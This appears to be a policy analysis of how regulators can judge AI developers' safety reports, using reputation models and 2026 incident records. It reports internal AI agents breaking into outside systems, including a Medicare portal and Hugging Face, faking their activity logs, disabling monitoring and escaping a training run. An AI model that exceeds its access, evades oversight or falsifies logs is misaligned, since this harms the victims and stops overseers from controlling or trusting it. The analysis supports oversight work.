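| Confirmed reports in the record | Chance that an opportunist would have told the truth each time | Chance that the developer is honest | Chance of danger after a new "safe" report |
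|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| 4 | 95% | 55% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 2.2% |

Admitting one problem that an opportunist would almost certainly have hidden is stronger evidence of honesty than admitting four that it would probably have disclosed. The regulator's starting belief also matters. If it had put the chance of honesty at 20% instead of 50%, the four reports in the third row would have raised it only to 38%, and the estimated chance of danger after a new "safe" report would be 13%.

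In this example, confirming a favorable safety report doesn't change the regulator's estimate of t. If the regulator learns that an earlier model really was safe, it knows the report was true, but an opportunist with the same model would have sent the same report. To judge t, the regulator has to consider what an opportunist would have reported given the same facts.

### What people did when one round counted for more

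Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) tested a game based on Sobel's in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. In their opening wartime example, German intelligence took over the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and at first kept sending Moscow accurate information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a lie at a key moment.

Their experiment involved 417 people, mostly students in Paris, between 2007 and 2019. In each of 20 periods, a sender saw whether a secret number was 0 or 1 and told the receiver, truthfully or not, which it was. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1. Receivers earned more the closer their choice was to the secret number, and human senders earned more the further away it was. The receiver learned the secret number after every period. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

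One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. Receivers knew this, and they knew that human senders lied half the time on average. In the main version, receivers didn't know what the senders earned.

If everybody reasoned perfectly, a human sender would do equally well by lying in the first period or waiting until the fifth. Lying at once earns 0.38, then 2.00 over the next four periods from a receiver who no longer believes anything. Waiting earns 0.29 over the first four periods and 2.09 in the fifth, for the same total of 2.38. About 14% of human senders would wait. After four true messages, the sender's reputation would be at its best, and the receiver would put the chance that the sender was a computer at 65%, up from 20%. Yet the chance of a lie would jump from 8% in the fourth period to 35% in the fifth, because any human who had waited that long would lie then.

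Of the human senders, 28% told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods (in units a hundred times smaller), against 292 for senders who lied earlier. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% never became more cautious from one period to the next, including at the fifth. Only 24% grew more trusting or stayed the same up to the fourth period and then became more cautious. They had higher expected earnings, 695 points against 615.

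Ettinger and Jehiel think most receivers applied the average rate of lying to every period. After four true messages, such a receiver would calculate an 80% chance that the sender is a computer and only a 10% chance that the next message is false. But 22% of all pairings involved a human who lied for the first time in the fifth period, slightly more than the 20% that involved a computer. A regulator would make the same mistake if it judged a developer's report on its most valuable model by the developer's average truthfulness on routine reports.

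Receivers did better when they knew what the senders gained. In that version, 19% of human senders used the tactic, and from the third of five rounds it no longer earned senders noticeably more than lying earlier. Having been deceived this way before also made receivers more cautious. In the last two rounds of the main version, 30% of previously deceived receivers became cautious at the fifth period, compared with 3% of the others. When receivers knew the senders' gains, the figures were 60% and 17%.

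The percentages shouldn't be applied to AI companies, because the stakes averaged about €15 per person and the senders' interests were completely opposed to the receivers'. Human senders also had to lie 9 to 11 times in the 20 periods, so those who told the truth early had more lies left for later. In a version that ended after the fifth period and had no such quota, only 5% used the tactic. Neither the standard theory nor Ettinger and Jehiel's own explains that result.

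### What a run of "safe" reports can show

Even without confirming any report, a regulator can check whether a developer has reported "safe" suspiciously often. If one model in five is dangerous, an honest developer will report "safe" four times in a row 41% of the time, so a run of four is no cause for alarm. A run of twenty would happen only 1.2% of the time. By the usual 5% statistical standard, a run becomes suspicious at 14 reports, which would take three and a half years at four releases a year.

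The regulator can still learn a little from a short run of "safe" reports. An opportunist that always reports "safe" is certain to produce four in a row, and an honest developer is less likely to, so a 50% chance that the developer is honest falls to 29%. If the regulator then confirms that all four models were safe, the chance returns to 50%.

A developer that admits to some of its dangerous models is much harder to catch than one that hides them all. If it admits to half of them, it reports "safe" 90% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest developer. The regulator would need more than 80 reports, about 20 years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% standard.

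The result also depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous models. If that share is 5%, an honest developer has a 36% chance of sending 20 "safe" reports in a row. The share may be low because a careful developer might hold a model back and rework it until it falls below the threshold. A developer's successive models are also related, so if one is safe, the next is more likely to be. A long run of safe reports can't prove dishonesty on its own, but a regulator should treat it as a reason to ask for the underlying tests.

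Combining reports from several developers gives a larger sample sooner. If five honest developers each sent four reports, the chance of all 20 being "safe" would again be 1.2%. Receiving 20 "safe" reports would therefore suggest that somebody was misreporting or that the 20% figure was wrong, but it wouldn't identify who was misreporting.

Even when the regulator can confirm every report, a few true ones are weak evidence of honesty. A developer that lies in half of its reports has a 6% chance of sending four true ones in a row. Four reports confirmed as true can therefore rule out, at the 5% significance level, only a developer that lies more than 53% of the time. Twenty can rule out one that lies more than 14% of the time. These calculations assume that the developer lies at the same rate whatever the stakes, unlike Sobel's opportunist.

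### Lies that pass as honest mistakes

In Sobel's model, one false report exposes a liar, but an honest AI developer may also be wrong because its tests missed something. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to advisers whose information is unreliable. A dishonest adviser can then mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because each lie might have been an honest mistake. They assume that the dishonest adviser's interests are always opposed to the audience's, as when somebody talks up a share to sell it.

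Suppose a developer's tests are wrong 10% of the time. If the developer is honest, its reports will be wrong just as often. An opportunist that deliberately reverses a quarter of its results will be wrong 30% of the time. If the regulator initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be either, one wrong report lowers the probability that it is honest to 25%, not zero. Five correct reports then raise it to 54%, so an opportunist can regain the regulator's trust and lie again.

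A lie does less damage to a developer with a good reputation. If the regulator was 95% sure that the developer was honest, one wrong report lowers that confidence only to 86%.

Bénabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify. Regulators could similarly reduce what an AI developer gains from being believed, for example by requiring certain safeguards regardless of what the developer reports.

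In an experiment set in a financial market, Villeval found that people who cared about their reputation replaced lies that others could detect with lies they could deny. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a deniable lie would be choosing an easy safety test.

A regulator can check whether a developer's errors tend to be too reassuring. If honest errors are equally likely to be too reassuring or too alarming, the chance that six in a row are too reassuring is 1.6%. But honest tests may miss a capability more often than they find one that isn't there, so the regulator should first find out how often each kind of error occurs in tests by outsiders.

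### Honest developers that shade their reports

Concern for reputation can also make an honest developer less truthful. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects the adviser of a bias towards one choice. The adviser then has a reason to lie to avoid looking biased. If it cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. In the repeated version of the game, the adviser cares about its reputation only because it wants the decision maker to follow its good advice later.

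An honest developer in the running example has the same temptation to misreport. A "safe" report lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that the developer is honest from 50% to 44%, and a report of danger raises it to 100%, because opportunists always report "safe". An honest developer with a safe but unimportant model might therefore report danger so that the regulator believes it about a more important model next year. This works only if the regulator can't easily show that the warning was wrong.

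If honest developers reported one safe model in 20 as dangerous, a report of danger would be true 83% of the time instead of always. A record full of warnings is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it appears, particularly if the warnings were vague or delayed only minor products.

Chen and Ishida (2015) show that even unbiased experts may deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation, so a developer that bluntly dismisses fashionable fears isn't necessarily being frank either.

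Some developers mainly want to look competent. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study experts who want others to think their information is accurate, and whose audience later compares the report with the facts. These experts typically don't report what they have observed, and can credibly convey only part of it. If 20% of models are dangerous and a test is right 75% of the time, a model that tests as "dangerous" has only a 43% chance of being dangerous. A developer that only wants its report to turn out correct will therefore report "safe", even though a 43% chance of danger is far above what the regulator would accept. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for the test result as well as the developer's conclusion.

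### Why reputation needs patience and many dealings

The most encouraging general result on reputation is a 1992 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) explains that if the audience thinks the sender might be committed to a particular reporting policy, the theorem implies that a very patient sender will do almost as well as if it could commit to that policy. This holds in every equilibrium.

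A regulator can't keep disregarding reports that turn out to be true, because each one strengthens its belief that the developer is honest. Suppose the regulator starts with a 5% belief that the developer is honest, and disregards a report if it thinks the chance that the report is true is 75% or less. Each time a disregarded report turns out to be true, the regulator's belief in the developer's honesty grows by at least a third of its previous value. This can happen at most 10 times before the regulator has to start taking the reports into account.

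Ten dealings may be too many. If they all come at the start, they make up 65% of the relationship's total value to a developer with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 10% if the factor is 0.99. At one summary a quarter, they would take two and a half years, even if the truth came out after each one. Developers may not wait that long, so the theorem gives little reason to trust a new reporting system with few dealings and slow confirmation.

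The theorem also protects the developer's interests rather than the regulator's. The policy the developer would most like to be known for may not be honest. In the running example, the regulator will release a model if the chance that it is above the threshold is 25% or less. Suppose 40 out of 100 models are dangerous, so the regulator would hold them all back without more information. The developer could report all 60 safe models and 20 of the dangerous ones as safe. A "safe" report would then be false 25% of the time, and the regulator would still release the model.

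Mathevet and colleagues model how a sender manages its reputation in the equilibrium it likes best. When its reputation is very high, it always lies about bad news, and the audience still believes it. At lower levels it sometimes lies, generally more often as its reputation improves. The researchers cite Toyota and Volkswagen as anecdotal examples of companies that relaxed their standards at the height of their popularity. Their model assumes that each audience member acts only once and that everyone learns the truth after every report. A regulator that stays in place for years could be more demanding, but it will usually learn less about whether past reports were true.

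*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that if others see a player's conduct only imperfectly, an opportunist can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to follow if everyone knew its character. Because one wrong report does little damage to a good reputation, the opportunist keeps lying occasionally. The errors accumulate, and in the very long run the audience works out what kind of player it is.

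This is compatible with the 1992 theorem because the exposure may come so late that a developer hardly cares about it. The result also depends on the opportunist's character staying the same, and it applies to a particular setting. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, describes this setting as an informed player facing a series of short-lived opponents. An honest developer needn't lose its reputation, because its errors still look honest. But the result doesn't establish how many reports the audience will need, and a regulator that receives four a year can't count on exposing an opportunist before an important release.

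### Lying costs and kept promises

Most companies fall somewhere between Sobel's friend and enemy. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender that dislikes lying, though only the sender knows how much. It faces a series of receivers who each act once and can compare its past messages with the facts. In the main model, no possible sender dislikes lying enough to resist doing it when it expects the receiver to believe the lie.

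Even so, a developer benefits when the regulator is unsure how much it minds lying. Suppose 40% of models are safe, the regulator approves a model only if it is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous, and the developer most reluctant to lie dislikes lying 80% as much as it values an approval. A very patient developer that doesn't mind lying could get 73 models out of 100 approved in its best equilibrium, even though only 40 are safe. If the regulator knew that the developer didn't mind lying, the developer would get at most 40 approved.

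A sender can exploit its reputation by lying, then rebuild it by telling the truth. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the sender most reluctant to lie sometimes does so while the receivers are still learning, so a lie doesn't prove that the sender is the worst kind. A regulator that sees several truthful reports after a lie can't conclude that the developer has reformed, because rebuilding trust may be part of the same strategy.

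Pei then allows for senders who would never find a lie worthwhile. The mere possibility of such senders can leave dishonest ones worse off. A moderately honest sender can now do well by imitating the most honest one, so it has less reason to lie. When moderately honest senders lie less, a dishonest sender finds it harder to pass off its lies as theirs. Having some developers with very strict standards may therefore help the regulator judge the others.

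Safety frameworks also contain promises, such as to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) consider a patient company that announces what it will do and then does it or doesn't. An honest company always keeps its word but chooses carefully what to promise. An opportunist can promise anything. Later customers see whether the company kept its earlier promises.

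An honest company may do badly if customers believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality. The company then avoids promising it, so customers never find out that they were wrong. In one example, high quality is worth providing 80% of the time, and an honest company would earn an average of 0.80 per period if customers trusted it but earns nothing under this suspicion.

The problem almost disappears if customers know that the company sometimes can't choose what quality it provides. An honest company must then occasionally promise high quality, so customers can't take the promise as proof of opportunism. In the same example, if the company can provide only high quality 1% of the time and only low quality another 1%, it gets at least 0.78, provided it is patient enough.

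A regulator that treats ambitious safety promises as a sign of bad faith could push honest developers towards weak ones. It would do better to record each promise in terms specific enough to check, and whether the developer kept it. If every developer had to make certain promises, making them would no longer be evidence of a developer's character.

### Weighing a record in practice

The regulator should weight each past report by how much the developer stood to gain by lying in it, because honesty about minor releases is a poor guide to honesty about a major one. A record in which the stakes rose step by step is much better evidence. If an opportunist would have told the truth 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in four successive confirmed reports, the probability that the developer is honest rises from 50% to 85%, and a new "safe" report lowers the estimated probability of danger to 3.7%.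 If the opportunist would have told the truth 95% of the time in each of the four, the probability of honesty rises only to 55%, and the new report lowers the probability of danger only to 10%.

Regulators can sometimes raise the stakes gradually, for instance by first relying on a developer's word about a limited release. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that stakes grow over time in a repeated cheap-talk game when the possible conflict of interest is large. In their game the receiver has private information about the conflict, so the paper supports the general idea of starting small better than any particular schedule. The early steps must also tempt an opportunistic developer to mislead the regulator, or they won't help reveal whether the developer is an opportunist.

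The regulator should keep separate counts of the reports it has confirmed, those it has found to be wrong, and those nobody has checked. Suppose that, as before, an opportunist had a 20% chance of lying in each of the four earlier reports, but each lie had only a 30% chance of being discovered. The opportunist would then have had a 94% chance of getting through each report without being caught. Four reports without a scandal would raise the probability that the developer is honest from 50% to only 56%, compared with 71% if the regulator had confirmed all four. After a new "safe" report, the estimated probability of danger would be 9.9% instead of 6.8%.

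Confirmation has to come from a source other than the developer, and it should cover the claim that mattered. Confirming that the developer ran a test on the date it gave doesn't show that the test could have found the danger. Confirmed admissions should count for more than confirmed reassurances, for the reason given above. If a report was wrong, the regulator should ask what the developer knew when it wrote the report. A wrong report that matches the test logs damages the developer's credibility much less than one that doesn't.

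In the models, honesty is a lasting trait of a single player. A company's honesty depends on who runs it and what they stand to gain, so it can change with new leaders or owners. A new chief executive may overrule the safety team that wrote the earlier reports. A buyer may have paid for the company's good name and want to recover the cost quickly.

Suppose a developer's record leads a regulator to put the chance that it is honest at 71%, and the company then changes hands. If there is an even chance that its character stays the same, and otherwise the regulator knows nothing about its honesty, the chance that it is honest falls to 60%. The estimate of danger after a "safe" report rises from 6.8% to 9.0%. The regulator could put more weight on the old record if the same people still run the tests, can delay a release and report to the board. By the same reasoning, a developer with a bad record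 gets a partly fresh start under new management. If the regulator was certain that the old company was dishonest, the chance of honesty rises to 25%, and a "safe" report would leave the estimate of danger at 16%.

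## Comparing past reports with what later came out

A regulator can weigh a developer's record only after someone has compiled it, and outsiders can't compile it from California's files. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records law, and the Office will summarise them only once a year, in anonymised form. Outsiders instead have to use company announcements, news reports, court papers and whatever governments release.

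For each report, the record should contain the developer's exact claim, its date, and any later evidence that bears on it. For an incident, it should also show when the incident happened, when the developer found out, when the developer told the victim and the authorities, when the public learned of it, and who disclosed it first.

### One incident in detail

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved both public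 and non-public data from the Medicare site.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the break-in. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which reflects badly on its monitoring but not on its honesty. It then took about 29 days to tell the agency, and only this part of the delay can show whether OpenAI was slow to pass on bad news.

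The Australian government was mostly responsible for the next 13 days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for all 97 days, though calling the agency directly might have saved some of them.

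Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email was five paragraphs long, so a regulator could reasonably ask what OpenAI needed to learn between 12 August and 10 September before sending it.

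The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records. Albanese later said much the same, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, though he called the delay "way too long" and the use of a public inbox unacceptable. The report was late but seems to have been accurate about patient data. It is less clear whether it was complete. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports should be timely, thorough and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Australia was still checking whether the agent had affected three other government health sites.

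The record should describe what happened rather than rely on how serious anyone said it was. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and a week later the Prime Minister expressed "extreme concern" about it to OpenAI's chief executive.

### The incidents of 2026

The table lists six disclosures about AI agents that entered outside systems, ordered by when the events began. Where the developer hasn't given the date it found out, the table gives the period in which it must have found out.

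| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard | Who spoke first | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | Between April and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Not under SB 53 |
| Google: three companies | May | Between May and September | September | Google confirmed it | No clear duty under SB 53 |
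| OpenAI: a German website | May | Some weeks before the September report | September | The press | Not under SB 53; possibly under the EU code |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency on 10 September; public on 23 September | OpenAI to the agency; the Prime Minister to the public | Not under SB 53; no clear duty in Australia |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | July, from Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account; it had noticed irregular activity in May | 16 July; OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Hugging Face | Not under SB 53, according to California; reported to the EU's AI Office |
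| Meta: outside systems | By August | By August | August | Meta | Not under SB 53 |

In the first two OpenAI cases to become public, someone else disclosed the incident before the company did. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's. Reuters made the German case public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the case for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

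The ranges in the other companies' rows are much wider. Anthropic waited three months to disclose its first breach if it found out in April, but one day if it found out on 29 July. A regulator can narrow these ranges by asking for the date of the first internal message that described the event. Until it has those dates, it shouldn't rank Anthropic, Google and Meta by how promptly they reported.

The order in which incidents become public can also mislead readers about which happened first. In a Google test in May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) describes this as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach came before it.

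### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion to California within 15 days if it had been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Three of the four parts of the definition clearly don't fit the incident. Two of them, on model weights and loss of control, require death or injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but they hurt nobody. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way such a risk can arise, but the outcome must still meet the law's threshold for casualties or damage. Hugging Face said the agents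 had accessed five customer datasets, which doesn't meet that threshold.

The fourth part, on models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, is harder to dismiss. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The fourth part makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software, so the exception doesn't clearly apply.

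A regulator could therefore have argued that the exception didn't apply. It would still have needed to show that the faked logs were meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and that they demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 gives little guidance on how to show that higher risk. Snow also gave his view about two weeks before METR published its findings. Offices that have to classify an incident early should review it when an independent account appears.

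A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, which other laws cover, but less so when the intruder is the company's own model, because the intrusion is then evidence about the risk the law was written to address.

The narrow definition was partly deliberate. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that legislators had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents before they passed SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He said so while running for Congress, and courts can't test the claim because SB 1047 was vetoed.

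As a result, a developer's lack of incident reports in California proves very little. Every company in the table could have had the incidents listed there and still have had nothing it was required to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### What OpenAI has proposed since

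In August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information". OpenAI also wanted stronger protections to stop models getting around a developer's internal security.

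This would be an improvement, because it would cover tests and wouldn't require anyone to have been hurt. But because of the word "and", it might not cover an agent that took over a public website without reading anything confidential, and the German case may have been of this sort. The Medicare break-in would probably qualify, since the agent read non-public files. The quoted passage is also about monitoring, and doesn't specify how soon a developer would have to report what the monitoring found, or to whom.

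OpenAI made a separate promise about its own disclosures. After the German case came out, it said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published a framework on 16 September. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes OpenAI as saying it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

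According to an Australian official's email of 18 September, which cited news reports, the framework meant OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare break-in and run from 12 August, they would have fallen on 20 and 28 August. However, if a deadline runs from when an incident is "ready for disclosure", OpenAI controls the starting date. A regulator should record both the date OpenAI found out about an incident and the date it classified the incident as ready.

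The EU's Code of Practice already had a stricter rule. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it, and The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the code. This undercuts OpenAI's statement that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says in its defence that the German case looked to it like a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face case was a security incident that affected another company. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets the developer choose which deadline applies by how it classifies the event.

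### Developers' claims and outside findings

A regulator also needs to compare what a developer said about a model with what others found when testing the same version with the same safeguards. California's complaint against OpenAI says that the company puts safeguards on its public models but leaves out or removes them during training and experiments. An accurate test of a public model may therefore reveal little about how an internal one behaves.

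The Hugging Face attack allows an unusually close comparison because there are several accounts of it. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the intruder took between 9 and 13 July, and traced its route back to an OpenAI test environment. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's side. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI agreed that its models were responsible and said that the main one was an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

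These accounts agree on what the agents did but disagree on what OpenAI had said about its controls beforehand and when it knew the controls were failing.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI did say that, the best evidence against it is the company's later admission, reported by NPR, that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The assurance was a lie only if the people who wrote it knew that this monitoring was missing.

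OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. These accounts could all be true, because staff can notice strange behaviour without realising that agents have escaped.

METR's outside investigation provided good evidence about the agents but almost none about whether OpenAI had been candid. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Regulators should check an independent report's scope before treating it as confirmation of anything the developer said.

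OpenAI also claims that no other incident was as severe. The state disputes this and points to the Medicare break-in, Myrow (2026) reports in an interview with NPR, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The complaint also cites an attack in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No agreed scale exists for comparing a stolen dataset with control of a company's own servers, so the regulator should ask for the list of incidents and rank them itself.

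After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better and increasing its monitoring. On 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim days later, but containment had not.

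The largest gap in the record is still between the 27 publicly disclosed losses of control and the more than 80 that OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state. NPR says the larger number also exceeds what outside researchers have found. The larger number isn't a count of successful attacks, and some cases may have been trivial. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, which would not be enough to tell the trivial cases from the serious ones. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence. A settlement could end the case before then.

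### Scorecards

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies against detailed criteria based on eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may have had excellent security and said nothing about it, perhaps for good reason. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, but the following year its agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company. The score was still correct as a measure of how much OpenAI had disclosed about its promises, but it shouldn't lower a regulator's estimate of how likely a particular OpenAI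 model is to be dangerous.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the drop overstates how much any one developer's openness declined. IBM's score makes it harder for other companies to argue that such disclosure is impractical.

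The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. These grades combine evidence about conduct with the panel's judgement of what would be adequate. A low grade for lacking a convincing plan isn't evidence that a company has misreported anything, even if a regulator shares the panel's judgement.

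All three projects are most useful to a regulator when read item by item, because the totals mix promises that matter for the report in question with many that don't. If the report is about the security of model weights, for example, the regulator should look up that item and see what evidence the company gave for it.

### Late, false, broken or mistaken

A list of discrepancies can make very different conduct look alike. Lying about a test, reporting an incident a month late, abandoning a promise and misreading one's own data would each appear as a single entry. To classify the entries, the regulator needs to know what the developer knew and when.

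A false statement is damaging if the developer had evidence against it at the time. Test logs and internal messages can show this, but an outcome alone usually can't. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its oversight of experiments belongs in this category if the state proves it, and should stay marked "alleged" until then.

A late report can be accurate in every detail, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal may have been. The regulator should count the delay from the day the developer found out, and ask whether anyone could have prevented harm in the meantime. In the Medicare case, the flaw stayed open during the 29-day delay, and other attackers could have used it.

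A regulator can record a broken promise only if the promise was specific. The five-day limit in the EU code is specific enough, where it applies. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are a weaker case, because the company never plainly promised to publish all of them. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI also says that its risk assessments draw, where applicable, on investigations of serious incidents. Its security team had documented the Medicare break-in before the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a regulator could ask whether the people who assessed Astra knew about the break-in.

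An honest error is a claim that was wrong but matched the evidence the developer had. The regulator should check that the developer corrected it promptly after finding out, because leaving a known error in a report misleads its readers.

These distinctions matter a lot in the running example. The regulator there thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, so a "safe" report alone lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 11%. The table uses illustrative guesses about how often each type of developer would produce each finding.

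| What the regulator finds | How often an honest developer would produce it | How often an opportunist would | Chance that the developer is honest | Chance of danger after a new "safe" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest error | 10% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| A late report | 20% | 60% | 25% | 16% |
| A statement that looks knowingly false | 2% | 30% | 6% | 19% |

The 2% allows for the chance that the regulator has misread the logs. Even with that allowance, one such statement makes the next "safe" report almost worthless, while an honest error doesn't affect its value. If the regulator recorded both as "inaccurate report", it would be much too harsh on some developers and too lenient on others.

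### Credit for bad news that nobody asked for

A regulator compiling a record of a developer's past reports can easily end up looking only for faults. Developers also publish findings that hurt them, and regulators should give them credit for this to the extent that an opportunistic developer would have withheld the findings.

Suppose 90% of honest developers and 30% of opportunists would report a breach that no outsider knows about. If a developer reports one, the chance that it is honest rises from 50% to 75%, and a new "safe" report from it lowers the estimated chance of danger to 5.9%. If the victim has already published the story, as with OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face, even an opportunist will confirm it, so the admission is no evidence of honesty.

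The Medicare disclosure falls somewhere in between. OpenAI deserves credit for emailing Services Australia, which learned of the break-in 84 days after it happened and might never have noticed it otherwise. But OpenAI was reviewing its old runs because of Hugging Face, and investigators were already asking questions. An opportunist might well have disclosed the break-in too, for fear that somebody else would find the evidence. If 60% of opportunists would have done so, the chance of honesty rises only to 60%, and the estimated chance of danger after a "safe" report falls to 9.1%.

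Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. Mission Local describes the later announcements by Anthropic and Meta as following OpenAI's. Once one developer has admitted to such breaches, others may expect outsiders to start looking for theirs. Still, a developer that comes forward early takes more of a risk than one that waits until most of its rivals have done so.

The Associated Press reports that in November OpenAI also released an unfavourable study, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A finding about models in general is less damaging to a company than an admission about its own controls, such as OpenAI's October report that internal agents could disable monitoring. California cited both in its complaint. The regulator should give OpenAI credit for the October admission even if it also uses the report as evidence that the controls were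 poor, because the same document can show that a developer is honest and that its model is dangerous.

### Failures that nobody has found

The record includes only events that somebody noticed and made public. A short list may mean that a developer had few failures, through care or luck, or that it failed to notice them or kept them quiet.

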